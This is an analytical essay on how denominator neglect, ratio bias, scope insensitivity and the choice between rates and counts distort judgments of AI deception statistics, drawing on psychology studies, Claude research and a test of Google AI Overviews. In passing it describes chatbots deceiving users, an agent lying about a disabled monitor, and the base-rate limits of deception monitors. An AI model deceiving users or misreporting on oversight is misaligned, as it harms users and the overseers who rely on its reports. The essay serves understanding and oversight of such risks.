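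Comparisons between two versions of one model carry the same risk. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it. The drug halved the death rate, from 10 percent to 5 percent. When people saw the numbers without a picture, 71 percent of those with poor numerical skills and 25 percent of those with good skills overestimated the drug's benefit. A developer who reports 80 deceptions in a large trial of an old model and 5 in a small trial of its successor could cause the same misunderstanding without stating anything false.

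Expertise doesn't prevent denominator neglect. Reyna describes a question that she and Adam asked 82 physicians and nearly 400 other people, most of them high school students. A disease affects 10 percent of people, and a test gives the right answer for 80 percent of those who have it and 80 percent of those who don't. If someone tests positive, is the chance that they have the disease closer to 30 percent or 70 percent? The answer is about 30 percent, because there are so many more healthy people that false positives outnumber true positives. Most people picked 70 percent, and physicians made this mistake too.

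Anyone who monitors AI systems for deception faces the same problem with a much rarer condition. Suppose 100,000 of a day's 100 million conversations are deceptive, and a monitor catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 99,000 deceptive conversations and 999,000 others, so only 9 percent of its alerts will be correct. An overseer who forgets how many conversations contain no deception will believe nearly every alert, and may report over a million deceptions that day. OpenAI attached a similar warning to its estimates about distress, because it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

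A strong reaction to a numerator can be reasonable. Reyna cites the American smallpox vaccinations of 2003 as a case of denominator neglect. After 17 of about 25,000 people vaccinated developed heart problems, the Institute of Medicine and two states recommended suspending the programme. The rate was about 0.07 percent, slightly below the chatbot's. But smallpox was no longer in circulation, so the vaccine protected people only against a hypothetical attack, and even a small risk could have outweighed that benefit. Establishing denominator neglect requires evidence that people would have decided differently if the same rate had been expressed in other numbers.

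### Doubts about the evidence

Passerini and colleagues suspect that the experiments partly created the bias they found. In one problem, researchers told participants that two lotteries had identical odds but that one might feel less likely to produce a win. They then asked which lottery felt more likely to produce a winning ticket, without letting participants answer "neither". A cooperative participant could reasonably conclude that the researchers wanted a feeling rather than a calculation.

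When Passerini and colleagues gave students the original problem, 45 percent skipped the choice to indicate that the lotteries were equally good. This rose to 87 percent when the researchers removed the sentence about feelings, and to 90 percent when they also used a neutral question and offered a "no preference" option. In another experiment, about half the people choosing between bowls of folded tickets said they had no preference and were choosing only because they had to. In one version, where a tenth of the tickets lost money, adding "no preference" as an answer reduced biased choices from 81 percent to 10 percent.

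This is a serious objection to experiments that offer equal odds. It doesn't explain why people would choose a 9-in-100 chance over a 1-in-10 chance, since every problem Passerini and colleagues tested had two equal ratios. "No preference" would have been a wrong answer to the jelly-bean choice, where the odds were unequal.

In two experiments, Lefèbvre, Vieider and Villeval (2009), in *The Ratio Bias Phenomenon*, found that ratio bias disappeared when people had enough money at stake and the order of the questions could not affect the result. They also found no bias when different people judged the two ratios. They concluded that the bias's relevance to policy was "doubtful at best".

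Other experiments with money had different results. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, designed an experiment to separate ratio bias from carelessness. They offered people a choice between 1 in 10 and 7 in 100, and another between 1 in 10 and 13 in 100, where the larger bowl was the better choice. Careless people should make about as many mistakes in both, whereas people drawn to large numerators should make more when the larger bowl offers 7 in 100. Passerini and colleagues cite this experiment among those that confirmed the bias when people had an incentive to choose well.

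A survey experiment on politics by Pedersen (2016), *Ratio Bias and Policy Preferences*, is closer to how people encounter statistics about AI. Pedersen asked 1,007 Danes to choose between the status quo and a plan that would raise both taxes and the number of young people who complete an education. Some read that 8 out of every 100 young people failed to complete one, while others read that 5,600 did. Both groups also read that there were 70,000 young people in total. The extra tax was given as either 250 kroner a month or 3,000 kroner a year. Pedersen reports that these differences in wording strongly affected people's preferences, across most groups and largely regardless of how good they were with numbers.

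Pedersen's respondents had no money at stake, and each saw only one version of the figures. Most people who read about a chatbot's deception rate in the news are in the same position, so they may still show the bias that Lefèbvre and colleagues saw disappear under different conditions. Denominator neglect is probably weak when people stand to lose money by it and stronger when they are only forming an opinion.

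### Which number is missing

People who dismiss a 0.1 percent deception rate are making a different mistake from denominator neglect, which makes large counts seem more alarming than they should. For the chatbot, the rate is 100,000 conversations out of 100 million, and a person who gives the denominator too little weight will focus on the 100,000.

A person who dismisses a 0.1 percent rate of deception has not considered how many conversations it applies to. They may understand the ratio perfectly, but it is the same for a chatbot with 1,000 conversations a day as for one with 100 million.

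A regulator who thinks a 0.1 percent deception rate is too small to matter and a user who is frightened by 100,000 deceptions a day have both overlooked the total of 100 million daily conversations. Correcting one of these errors can worsen the other. If a regulator publishes the count to stop colleagues from dismissing the problem, users who see it without the denominator may conclude that the chatbot deceives them constantly.

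Denominator neglect could add to people's dismissal of rare deception when the ratio is written with small numbers. People who focus on the numerator will worry less about "1 in 1,000" than about "100,000 in 100 million", although the rates are the same. But denominator neglect wouldn't be the main cause, because someone who gave the 1 and the 1,000 the right weight would still not know how many deceptive interactions there were in total.

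Percentages can also correct overestimates of risk. *Correcting COVID-19 Risk Misperceptions via Information Provision* (Chiba, Haganuma and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the Japanese people surveyed overestimated their risks from the disease, and that recent infection statistics lowered their estimates when given as percentages but not as counts.

The chatbot with 100,000 deceptions a day also has 99.9 million conversations without a detected deception, and its developer could advertise that larger number instead. The two main theories of denominator neglect make different predictions about whether this would work. Reyna and Brainerd argue that people lose track of the total whatever the ratio, so a bowl with 90 winning tickets out of 100 should seem better than one with 9 out of 10. Epstein and his colleagues argue that people respond to large numbers of winners but also grasp small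 numbers more easily. Both tendencies favour the larger bowl when wins are rare, but they conflict when wins are common, so the bias should then disappear.

The evidence is inconclusive. People split almost evenly when Kirkpatrick and Epstein offered them a choice between 9 winning tickets out of 10 and 90 out of 100. When Passerini and colleagues tested students, most took the larger bowl if they had to choose, but most had no preference if given that option, which a developer's advertisement is unlikely to mention.

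### Safety in numbers

People can also give the denominator too much weight. In 1998, Yamaguchi asked Japanese students how likely they were to be harmed by threats such as an infectious disease in a foreign city. Some read that they would face the threat alone, and others that they would face it in a group of 10 or a much larger group. Group size made no difference to the danger, but students in larger groups thought they were safer. Yamaguchi called this the group-diffusion effect. He suggested that the students were applying a rule that is often sound, since a traveller walking through a strange city at night is safer in company.

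Price and Matthews (2009), in *From group diffusion to ratio bias*, found the same effect in California. Students imagined eating contaminated restaurant food or drinking contaminated water, along with 0, 9, 99 or 999 other people. Each person exposed had a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance of serious illness. Students rated their own chance of falling ill as lower when more people were exposed, although they had just read what the chance was.

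Price and Matthews doubted that feeling protected explained much of this. In a second experiment, students imagined themselves in a room where everyone had the same chance of winning, or losing, $50. On average, they judged both outcomes less likely when more people were in the room. Feeling protected by a crowd should not make people more pessimistic about winning. Price and Matthews concluded that the size of the group drew people's attention, so they gave the denominator too much weight.

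Their last experiment tested this by changing which numbers people saw. All 88 students learned the chance of illness, which was 10 percent or 30 percent. They also learned one or both of the numbers behind it:

| Also told | As the group grew, their own risk seemed |
|---|---|
| How many people were exposed | lower |
| How many people would probably fall ill | higher |
| Both | about the same |

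The second row shows ratio bias, and the first shows its opposite. In both, each person's true risk stayed the same, but the additional number changed how people felt about it.

Public statements about a chatbot could easily take all three forms. A developer might write that 100 million people use it and that it deceives in 0.1 percent of conversations, while a critic might write that it deceives in 100,000 conversations a day. If the experiment's results apply to these statements, users will feel safer than they should after reading the first and less safe than they should after reading the second. A statement with both numbers will avoid both errors.

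Giving people both numbers doesn't always prevent ratio bias. Yamagishi's participants had both and still showed it. Price and Matthews point out that his questionnaire listed the deaths beside each cause but mentioned the denominator only once, in the instructions, so people may have stopped thinking about it. A developer who puts the number of deceptions in a headline and the number of conversations in a footnote would repeat that design.

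The evidence for group diffusion is weaker than the evidence for ratio bias. The experiments by Price and Matthews were small, and each student judged a series of situations that differed mainly in their numbers, which could have led students to think group size ought to matter. An earlier American study found the effect in only two of six scenarios. The California groups stopped at 1,000 people. Yamaguchi's went up to a million, but most of the drop in perceived risk came between being alone and being in a group of 10. So a chatbot that grows from 10 million to 100 million users may not seem any safer.

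Users can also have good reason to find a product's popularity reassuring. If 100 million people use it, some will notice its faults and complain, and the developer has a reputation to protect. These safeguards work well for faults that people can see, but poorly for deception, which most users miss.

The number of other users does not directly affect an individual user's chance of being deceived, so an unjustified feeling of safety is a modest error for that user. It would be a larger error for a regulator. The experiments asked people only about their own risk, and a regulator who thinks about the whole population may not make this error. But a regulator who did find 100 million users reassuring would be mistaken, because another 100 million with the same habits would add 100,000 deceptions a day.

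## Scope insensitivity to the number of people deceived

A regulator may correctly calculate that another 100 million users would add 100,000 deceptions a day and still be no more concerned than before. Economists and psychologists call this scope insensitivity, which means that concern barely rises as the number of people or events affected rises. The errors described so far mostly come from never calculating the total, or from losing track of the number of conversations behind it. Someone who is insensitive to scope knows the total but responds to 100,000 deceptions much as they would to 1,000.

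Scope insensitivity is different from thinking that each deception is trivial. A person who puts the harm of an average deception at one cent should value preventing 1,000 a day at $10 and preventing 10 million a day at $100,000. These sums are modest, but they are proportional to the number of deceptions. A person who would spend the same amount in both cases, whether $10 or $100,000, is insensitive to scope.

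### Birds in oil ponds

The best-known experiment came out of the legal dispute over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the government to claim damages using contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay to protect something with no market price. The company hired economists to find out whether such surveys were accurate.

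Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, used questionnaires to ask 1,205 people in two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay, through higher prices, for nets to cover ponds of waste oil that kill migrating waterfowl that land in them. Each person read only one figure for the number of birds the nets would save.

| Birds saved per year | Average offer | Median offer |
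|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 |

People offered only a tenth more on average to save 100 times as many birds, a difference chance could easily produce. The result helped persuade a panel of experts advising the US government to require a "scope test" of any such survey used in a damage claim, in which separate groups read about different amounts of harm and their answers must differ. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this test.

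According to Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), the questionnaires also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. People who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three small shares, and may have ignored the numbers altogether. When a developer reports 100,000 deceptions a day alongside a rate of 0.1 percent, readers can likewise focus on the rate and ignore the number.

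### The same lives in a larger camp

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, varied the share of need met while keeping the number of lives saved fixed. They asked 162 students in Oregon whether a small country should send a plane with water-purifying equipment to Rwandan refugee camps of different sizes. The plane could keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. This would meet 45 percent of the need for clean water among the sick in a camp of 11,000, and 2 percent in a camp of 250,000. Students chose to send the plane to the small camps 93 percent of the time and to the large ones 59 percent of the time.

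Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because the researchers left out students who thought the plane would save more lives in a small camp. The remaining students marked down the large camps equally whether those camps already had 5 percent or 93 percent of the water they needed. If they had feared that scarce water would start a riot in a large camp, or that disease would spread again there, they should have been most reluctant where water was scarcest.

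In another experiment, 54 students compared plans to improve roads or employment at home with programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees, in a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000 people. They rated the programme for the smaller camp higher. When the researchers asked directly, 44 percent said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp and 14 percent said the larger.

Only one of these two results has replicated. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the experiments with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. Both attempts at the water-plane experiment reproduced the original result. In all three attempts at the other experiment, people preferred the programme that saved a smaller share of the camp, the reverse of the original result. The preference for proportions can therefore be strong, but it depends on how researchers ask the question.

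A third experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues shows how strong the preference can be. They asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds required more lives saved from treatments for deadlier diseases. In that group, the median answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28 percent gave the same number for every disease, and their median answer was only 100.

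### Why a larger number changes so little

Daniel Kahneman and others have suggested that people judge a problem by a single image that stands for all of it. Readers of the bird questionnaire would picture one bird soaked in oil, and that picture would be the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues quote the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

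If people judge AI deception this way, their concern will depend on which deception they picture. Someone who pictures a chatbot pretending to have opened a web page won't worry about 10 million cases a day, while someone who pictures a lie about a drug dose will be alarmed by ten.

However, images may matter less than they seem to. People often give more to save one identified victim than one unnamed victim. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes and concluded that the most important was the proportion of the at-risk group saved, rather than how easy a named person is to picture. An identified victim is usually the whole group at risk, so a rescue saves everyone.

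A second explanation is that people become less sensitive to each addition as a number grows, as they do with light and sound. Psychologists often describe this with a power function, in which φ is the actual size, ψ is the perceived size and k is a constant:

ψ = kφ^β

If β is 1, perceived size grows in proportion to actual size. In some studies of brightness β is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report that when Summers and others asked people about deaths in wars, β was 0.32. At that value, a war with 100 times as many deaths seems about 4.4 times as large (100^0.32). But β rose to 0.99 when the researchers gave the same losses as deaths per day, so β depends on how the losses are presented.

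An article published by the British Academy proposes that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they remember. Most disasters kill few people, so a toll that rises from 5 to 50 passes many of those they remember, while one that rises from 50,000 to 500,000 passes hardly any. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes evidence that compassion sometimes even falls as the number of victims rises. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, argues that people who would vigorously protect a single life value it less when many others are also in danger.

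A third explanation is evaluability, since few people have seen any daily count of AI deception that they could compare a new one with. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) describes an experiment by Hsee in which people priced second-hand dictionaries. One had 5,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 10,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the one that looked new, because anyone can judge a torn cover but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Similarly, people who saw only one figure would donate no more to save 200 polar bears than to save 100, but those who saw both would donate nearly twice as much to save 200.

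A proportion is easier to judge on its own because people know that 100 percent is the maximum. Erlandsson tested this with two medical projects that cost the same. One would treat all four patients who needed help, and the other would treat six of the 100 who needed it. Ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| How people judged the projects | 4 of 4 patients | 6 of 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating by people who saw one project | 73 | 44 |
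| Average rating by people who saw both | 80 | 63 |
| Average share of a budget, from people who saw both | 54 percent | 46 percent |
| Share of people choosing it when they had to pick one | 46 percent | 54 percent |

People paid more attention to the two extra patients when they saw both projects, and having to choose had a further effect, but nearly half still chose to treat fewer people. In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) offered a choice between saving 225 people out of 300 and 230 out of 920. According to *Proportion dominance in valuing lives*, many people favoured the higher proportion even when they saw both options, although they recognised on reflection that it was the wrong basis for deciding.

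The format of the comparison also matters. In a final task, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues showed students three treatments together, with the number of lives each would save. Most students now ranked the treatments by lives saved, and about 16 percent ranked them by proportion.

### The economists' objection

Many economists blame the bird study's result on a poor survey. Carson accepts that surveys can produce scope insensitivity, but argues that careful design and testing can generally prevent it. Critics of contingent valuation had claimed that almost nobody else had tested for scope insensitivity with separate groups, but Carson found more than 30 such tests. Two large surveys that he and others carried out in person, with extensive visual aids, found clear sensitivity to scope.

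The bird study's methods were rough. People filled in the questionnaires by themselves in a mall, and the researchers discarded 29 percent of the answers, including protest answers and implausibly large sums. When Carson reanalysed the data without the most extreme offers, he found that people would pay about a third more to save 100 times as many birds. The increase was statistically significant but small, and he concedes that the study is probably evidence of insensitivity.

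Schkade and Payne used the same questionnaire with 87 people who talked through their answers in front of an interviewer. The median offers were $25, $30 and $50. Schkade and Payne found no significant effect of scope, but Carson did, using a test that accounted for the order of the three numbers.

People can also have good reasons for giving similar answers. Carson imagines a survey in which one group can pay to preserve a habitat for five endangered species, and another can pay to preserve the same habitat for two of them. The second group may reason that the habitat will protect all five anyway. A survey about AI could easily have the same flaw. People asked what a developer should spend on a repair that prevents 1,000 deceptions a day may assume that the repair will also stop the model from deceiving everyone else.

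It is harder to say how much the answers should differ. In another study that Exxon paid for, people offered an average of $29 to protect one wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57. The single area contained about a tenth of the land, so people offered less than three times as much money to protect about ten times as much land. Carson thinks this clearly refutes scope insensitivity, because economic theory predicts only that people will pay more for more of a good. A critic could reply that people who offer so little for the other nine-tenths of the land are still fairly insensitive.

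The government panel had called a survey unreliable if its responsiveness to scope was "inadequate", but did not say what would be adequate. Desvousges, Mathews and Train proposed criteria in 2012 and applied them to a survey by Chapman and others, who replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). Nearly all earlier surveys had collected too little data to apply the criteria. The wider argument also continues. The OECD notes that in 2012 the economist Jerry Hausman still listed insensitivity to scope among his objections to these surveys, and that several economists wrote rebuttals.

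A person who wants some wild land to survive can reasonably care much less about the tenth wilderness area than about the first. That reasoning doesn't work well for deception, because the ten-millionth person whom a chatbot misleads about a drug dose is in as much danger as the first. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues similarly hold that saving 200 lives should usually be worth twice as much as saving 100. The exception is a deception that matters mainly as a warning, such as an agent's lie about a disabled monitor. An overseer might reasonably react almost as strongly to 1,000 of those lies as to 100,000.

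### Three chatbots

None of these experiments involved AI, so we can only predict what they imply for it. Suppose three chatbots hold 1 million, 100 million and 10 billion conversations a day, and each deceives in 0.1 percent of them. They then deceive 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million times a day. If the deceptions are equally serious on average, the third chatbot's deceptions do 10,000 times as much harm as the first's.

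If three groups of officials each read about one chatbot and say how much its developer should be prepared to spend on preventing deception, their answers will probably be much too close together. The table uses an assumed answer of $100,000 for the first case.

| Deceptions per day | Budget in proportion to the count | Budget if β = 0.32, as for deaths in wars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
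| 100,000 | $10 million | about $440,000 |
| 10 million | $1 billion | about $1.9 million |

If the officials responded like the people in the Atlanta malls, the second budget would be only about $110,000. Their budgets could also be much closer to proportional than those in the table, since people's judgments of war deaths rose almost in proportion to the number of deaths when they read daily figures. The prediction that the budgets will rise too slowly is much more likely to be right than any of these amounts.

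Officials who see all three chatbots together will probably rank them correctly and set budgets that differ more, but the ratio of the largest budget to the smallest may still be far below 10,000 to one. The comparison could also make them dismiss the first chatbot, because 1,000 deceptions a day seem negligible beside 10 million, even though they add up to 365,000 a year.

The results would probably change if the chatbots had equal traffic. If each had 100 million conversations a day, their deception rates would be 0.001 percent, 0.1 percent and 10 percent. Most people can tell that 10 percent is bad, so the third chatbot should stand out even to officials who see it alone. The first two might still seem alike, as two shares below 1 percent did in the bird study.

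The preference for proportions will probably distort decisions about repairs. Preventing 1,000 deceptions a day would eliminate deception by the first chatbot but reduce deception by the third by only 0.01 percent. The refugee experiments suggest that officials would approve the first repair more readily, even if both cost the same. That preference would be partly reasonable, because users of a chatbot that never deceives can stop checking its answers. But a developer could exploit the preference by dividing deception into narrow categories and announcing that it had eliminated one of them. "We have ended false claims about opening web pages" will probably impress people more than "we have reduced deception by 1 percent", even if the second prevents more deceptions.

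A regulator who receives one developer's count in March and another's in June judges each one alone. Both counts may cause alarm, and the regulator may then give 100,000 cases a day about as much attention as 10 million. Putting every developer's count in one table, in the same unit, would help. The regulator could also assign a value to preventing one deception of a given kind and multiply it by the count, which works even if both counts simply feel large.

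## Restating a rate as a daily or annual count

A regulator can multiply by a count only if somebody has converted the developer's rate into one. For the chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a deception rate of 0.1 percent becomes 100,000 deceptions a day, or 36.5 million a year. Readers can't work out the daily count without knowing how many conversations the chatbot holds, so those who become more worried when they see it may be responding to new information. The annual count adds no information, since readers already know how long a year is, and any further worry it causes is a reaction to the wording.

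Anyone who restates a rate as a count can choose the time period. The chatbot's 0.1 percent deception rate can be stated as either about 69 deceptions a minute or 365 million a decade.

### A business trip during the pandemic

Jie (2022), in *Frequency or total number?*, tested how people react when a rate is restated as a total. Participants imagined an urgent business trip to several cities in a foreign country during the COVID-19 pandemic. Three groups read the same infection rate in different forms: 1 in 10,000 people, 10 in 100,000, or 100 in 1,000,000. Two other groups read that 100,000 people in the country had the virus. All the groups except one of these last two also learned that the country had a billion people. Everyone then rated the risk of the trip on a five-point scale.

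The table shows results for the 350 people who passed an attention check. It uses Cohen's d, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What people read | Judged risk compared with "1 in 10,000" (d) |
|---|---|
| 10 in 100,000 | −0.10 |
| 100 in 1,000,000 | −0.17 |
| 100,000 people in total, population stated | 0.31 |
| 100,000 people in total, population not stated | 0.56 |

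The total seemed riskier than the ratios, and people who read it were less willing to travel. But responses to the three ratios did not differ reliably, even though the numerator grew a hundredfold. If people had responded only to the number of cases, "100 in 1,000,000" should have seemed the riskiest of the three.

The effect of 0.56 overstates how much the wording mattered, because people who didn't know the population could reasonably have imagined a small country, where 100,000 infections would make the trip much more dangerous. The effect of 0.31 comes from the fair comparison, in which Jie reports a statistically significant difference from only one of the three ratios, 100 in 1,000,000. Jie also found no reliable difference between the two groups who read the total, and took this as a sign that people ignored the population even when they had it. With only about 70 people in each group,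 though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

A larger experiment with 622 people extended the ratios to "100,000 out of the 1,000,000,000". Judged risk stayed flat as the numerator rose from 1 to 1,000, increased between 1,000 and 10,000, then stayed flat again. Jie suggests that people sort numbers of infections into ranges, such as acceptable and serious, and react only when a number moves into a new range. The evidence for this step is weak, because the increase barely reached significance on a one-sided test. If the step is real and applies to AI, "100 in 100,000 conversations" would worry people no more than "1 in 1,000", but "100,000 in 100 million" would worry them more.

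### Readers who don't multiply

Jie also asked people who had read a ratio how many people in the country had the virus. They knew the population was a billion and only had to pick from a list of round numbers, each ten times the last. In both experiments, about 46 percent answered correctly, and wrong answers were more often too low than too high. Jie had told them to answer quickly and by feel, which is probably how most people read a statistic in the news.

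People did much worse when the rate was a decimal. In a later experiment, 94 people read that the infection rate was 0.0001, and 68 chose the wrong total, 60 of them one that was too low. So a developer that publishes a deception rate and its daily traffic on the same page shouldn't expect readers to work out the count. Readers might do better with "0.1 percent" than with a decimal, but Jie did not test percentages.

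People can also believe a rate and a count that contradict each other. In January 2020, before Chinese authorities began publishing daily figures, Jie asked 119 people in China to predict how many of the country's 1.4 billion people would catch the coronavirus, and how many out of every 100,000 would. About 65 percent gave answers that could not both be right, and most of these predicted a higher rate than their own total implied. Officials who set limits on AI deception could make the same mistake. A committee might agree to tolerate deception in 0.1 percent of conversations, and also agree that the public should accept at most 1,000 deceptions a day, without noticing that a chatbot that deceived people in 0.1 percent of its 100 million daily conversations would meet the first limit but exceed the second a hundredfold.

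### Putting the rate beside the total

The obvious remedy is to publish both the rate and the count. Jie tested this in two experiments, with 398 and 391 people, using a scale from 0 to 100. Participants saw the rate as a decimal in one experiment and as a ratio in the other, and all of them knew the population size.

| What people read | Judged risk, rate written as "0.0001" | Judged risk, rate written as "1 in 10,000" |
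|---|---|---|
| Rate only | 26.9 | 36.9 |
| Rate, then total in brackets | 32.2 | 44.8 |
| Total, then rate in brackets | 30.4 | 45.6 |
| Total only | 48.8 | 45.5 |

Showing the decimal alongside the total lowered judged risk by more than a third, almost to the level of the decimal alone. Showing "1 in 10,000" alongside the total instead made no difference. Chance could explain the overall pattern in the last column's four averages, although people who read only the total judged the risk higher than people who read only the ratio.

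This complicates the earlier finding by Price and Matthews that students who saw both numbers were no longer swayed by either. Readers who see both can still be calm or worried depending on how the communicator writes the rate. Those who are calm may also not have understood the rate. Jie points out that people may struggle to tell 0.0001 from 0.00001, so some of those who rated the risk at about 30 may have read the decimal as "nearly nothing".

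Jie's participants were also judging the danger to themselves, as a chatbot's user would. A traveller's risk depends on the share of people infected, so a total of 100,000 should add nothing once the traveller knows the share. No participant judged the outbreak as a health minister would, so the experiments can't show whether a count improves an overseer's judgment.

### Every day or every year

A count of AI deceptions always covers some period, unlike Jie's totals, which described a single moment. Researchers have disagreed about whether a daily or an annual count sounds worse.

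Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, gave 46 undergraduates an article about mononucleosis, a viral illness. One version said that "a significant number of people" fell ill with it every day, and the other said every year. On a scale from 0 to 100, students rated their own chance of catching it at 22.00 on average after reading the daily version and 4.86 after reading the yearly version. In a second experiment, on radiation from mobile phones, the averages were 68 for the daily version and 26 for the yearly version.

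Chandran and Menon explain this with construal level theory, which holds that people picture near events concretely and distant ones abstractly, so "every day" makes a threat feel close. In a third experiment, on heart disease, the effect reversed when the article described people who averted the disease, and the daily version made students feel safer than the yearly one did.

But the students may also have been reasoning well, because a significant number of cases every day adds up to far more illness than a significant number every year. When Chandran and Menon asked what the phrase meant to them, students who read the daily version inferred that a larger proportion of people was at risk.

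In *How to make a risk seem riskier*, Bonner and Newell removed this ambiguity by giving numbers, such as 100 cancer deaths a day in Australia or 36,500 a year. Forty-eight students rated 11 causes of death in both formats, a week apart, on a scale from 0 to 25. This time the yearly figures seemed worse, with an average rating of 14.53 compared with 13.23 for the daily ones, and they were rated higher for every cause. The effect was modest, however, and 18 of the 48 students showed the opposite pattern.

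The two results are consistent if people judge by the number when they have one and otherwise by the period. Chandran and Menon expected something like this. But they also mention two other experiments, not reported in detail, in which the daily version still seemed riskier even though they supplied equivalent numbers.

The results of a larger test in England support neither side. Researchers told 770 people in their late forties and early fifties how many new cases of bowel cancer occur in an hour, a day or a year. All three groups put their own risk at around 50 out of 100. The daily figure did lead more people to choose to read about prevention, 57 percent compared with 46 percent in each of the other groups. It is unclear why a daily figure should work better than an hourly one.

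For the chatbot, choosing between "100,000 a day" and "36.5 million a year" therefore probably matters less than choosing between a rate and a count. If the period makes any difference, I expect the yearly figure to seem slightly worse to most people who see only one of the two figures.

Saying that something happens every day can mislead if the number is left out. "This chatbot deceives people every day" would be true of a chatbot that deceived someone in one of every 10 million conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that is about ten people. Its developer could reply that it gives people honest answers every day, which would also be true and just as uninformative.

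### 76,000 conversations a day

In research on Claude published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076 percent of conversations. They wrote that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Over a year, that would be nearly 28 million.

The multiplication is correct, but the rate comes from 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations during one week of December 2025, while the 100 million is an assumption. Sharma and colleagues call that assumption conservative because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. The 76,000 is therefore an estimate for a hypothetical chatbot with traffic on the scale of ChatGPT's and users who talk to it as people talk to Claude.

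A rate of 0.076 percent in 1.5 million conversations is about 1,140 cases, enough that chance would shift the daily estimate by only about 4,400 either way. Classification mistakes could shift it much more. The researchers used a language model to rate conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, and over 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That agreement is good for most purposes, but the estimate counts only severe cases, so a one-level disagreement can add or remove a conversation. An earlier filter also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have been rated.

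The 76,000 also includes conversations in which the user may not have believed the chatbot. The researchers looked separately for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048 percent of conversations, which would be 48,000 a day on the same assumption. They think this estimate is probably too low, because people who act on bad advice seldom come back to report it. They also searched conversations with moderate potential, so the 48,000 are not simply a subset of the 76,000.

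Claude most often distorted users' view of reality by agreeing too eagerly with something they already believed, so neither figure is a count of deceptions.

Still, this is a fair way to present a count, because the rate, the assumed traffic and the result appear within a few lines of each other. A reader who thinks 10 million conversations a day is more realistic can replace 76,000 with 7,600.

### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

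In April 2026, newspapers published a much larger number. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article.

The New York Times had asked an AI start-up called Oumi to test them. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI created to test language models. The overviews were right 85 percent of the time in October and 91 percent in February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. The number of wrong answers is then:

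wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share showing an overview × share of overviews that are wrong

The middle term, the share of searches that produce an overview, is easy to forget. TechSpot reported "more than 57 million" wrong answers an hour, which is a tenth of all searches. That count would be right only if every search produced an overview. Pew Research Center found overviews on 18 percent of the searches it studied in March 2025. They appeared for 8 percent of searches of one or two words and 53 percent of those with ten words or more.

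Overviews have since become much more common. Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives two July estimates of how many Google searches have them, 43 percent from Similarweb and 48 percent from Semrush, both analytics companies. EMARKETER's *Post-purchase searches top Google AI Overview rates across the funnel* gives 86.7 percent, but for a sample of searches by people thinking of buying something. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, explicitly assumed 50 percent, which gives 225 billion wrong answers a year.

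The next table applies four of these shares to Google's traffic. One column uses the 9 percent error rate that Oumi measured. The other uses an invented rate of 3 percent, in case ordinary searches are easier to answer than SimpleQA's questions.

| Share of searches with an overview | Where the share comes from | Wrong answers per hour at 9 percent | Wrong answers per hour at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
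| 18 percent | Pew Research Center | 9 million | 3 million |
| 43 percent | Similarweb | 22 million | 7 million |
| 50 percent | Chandler | 26 million | 9 million |
| 100 percent | Implied by TechSpot | 51 million | 17 million |

Using the 2026 shares, "tens of millions" is correct if answers to ordinary searches are wrong about as often as answers to SimpleQA questions, but too high if they are wrong only a third as often.

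Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the study had "serious holes" and did not reflect what people actually search for. The company also objected that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong and that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another. Either problem, if real, could cause a correct overview to be counted as an error.

The complaint about typical searches has some merit. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that a question got into SimpleQA only if at least one AI model had failed it during screening, which raises the error rate. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, that the complaint is "somewhat valid" but that tests by outsiders are crucial.

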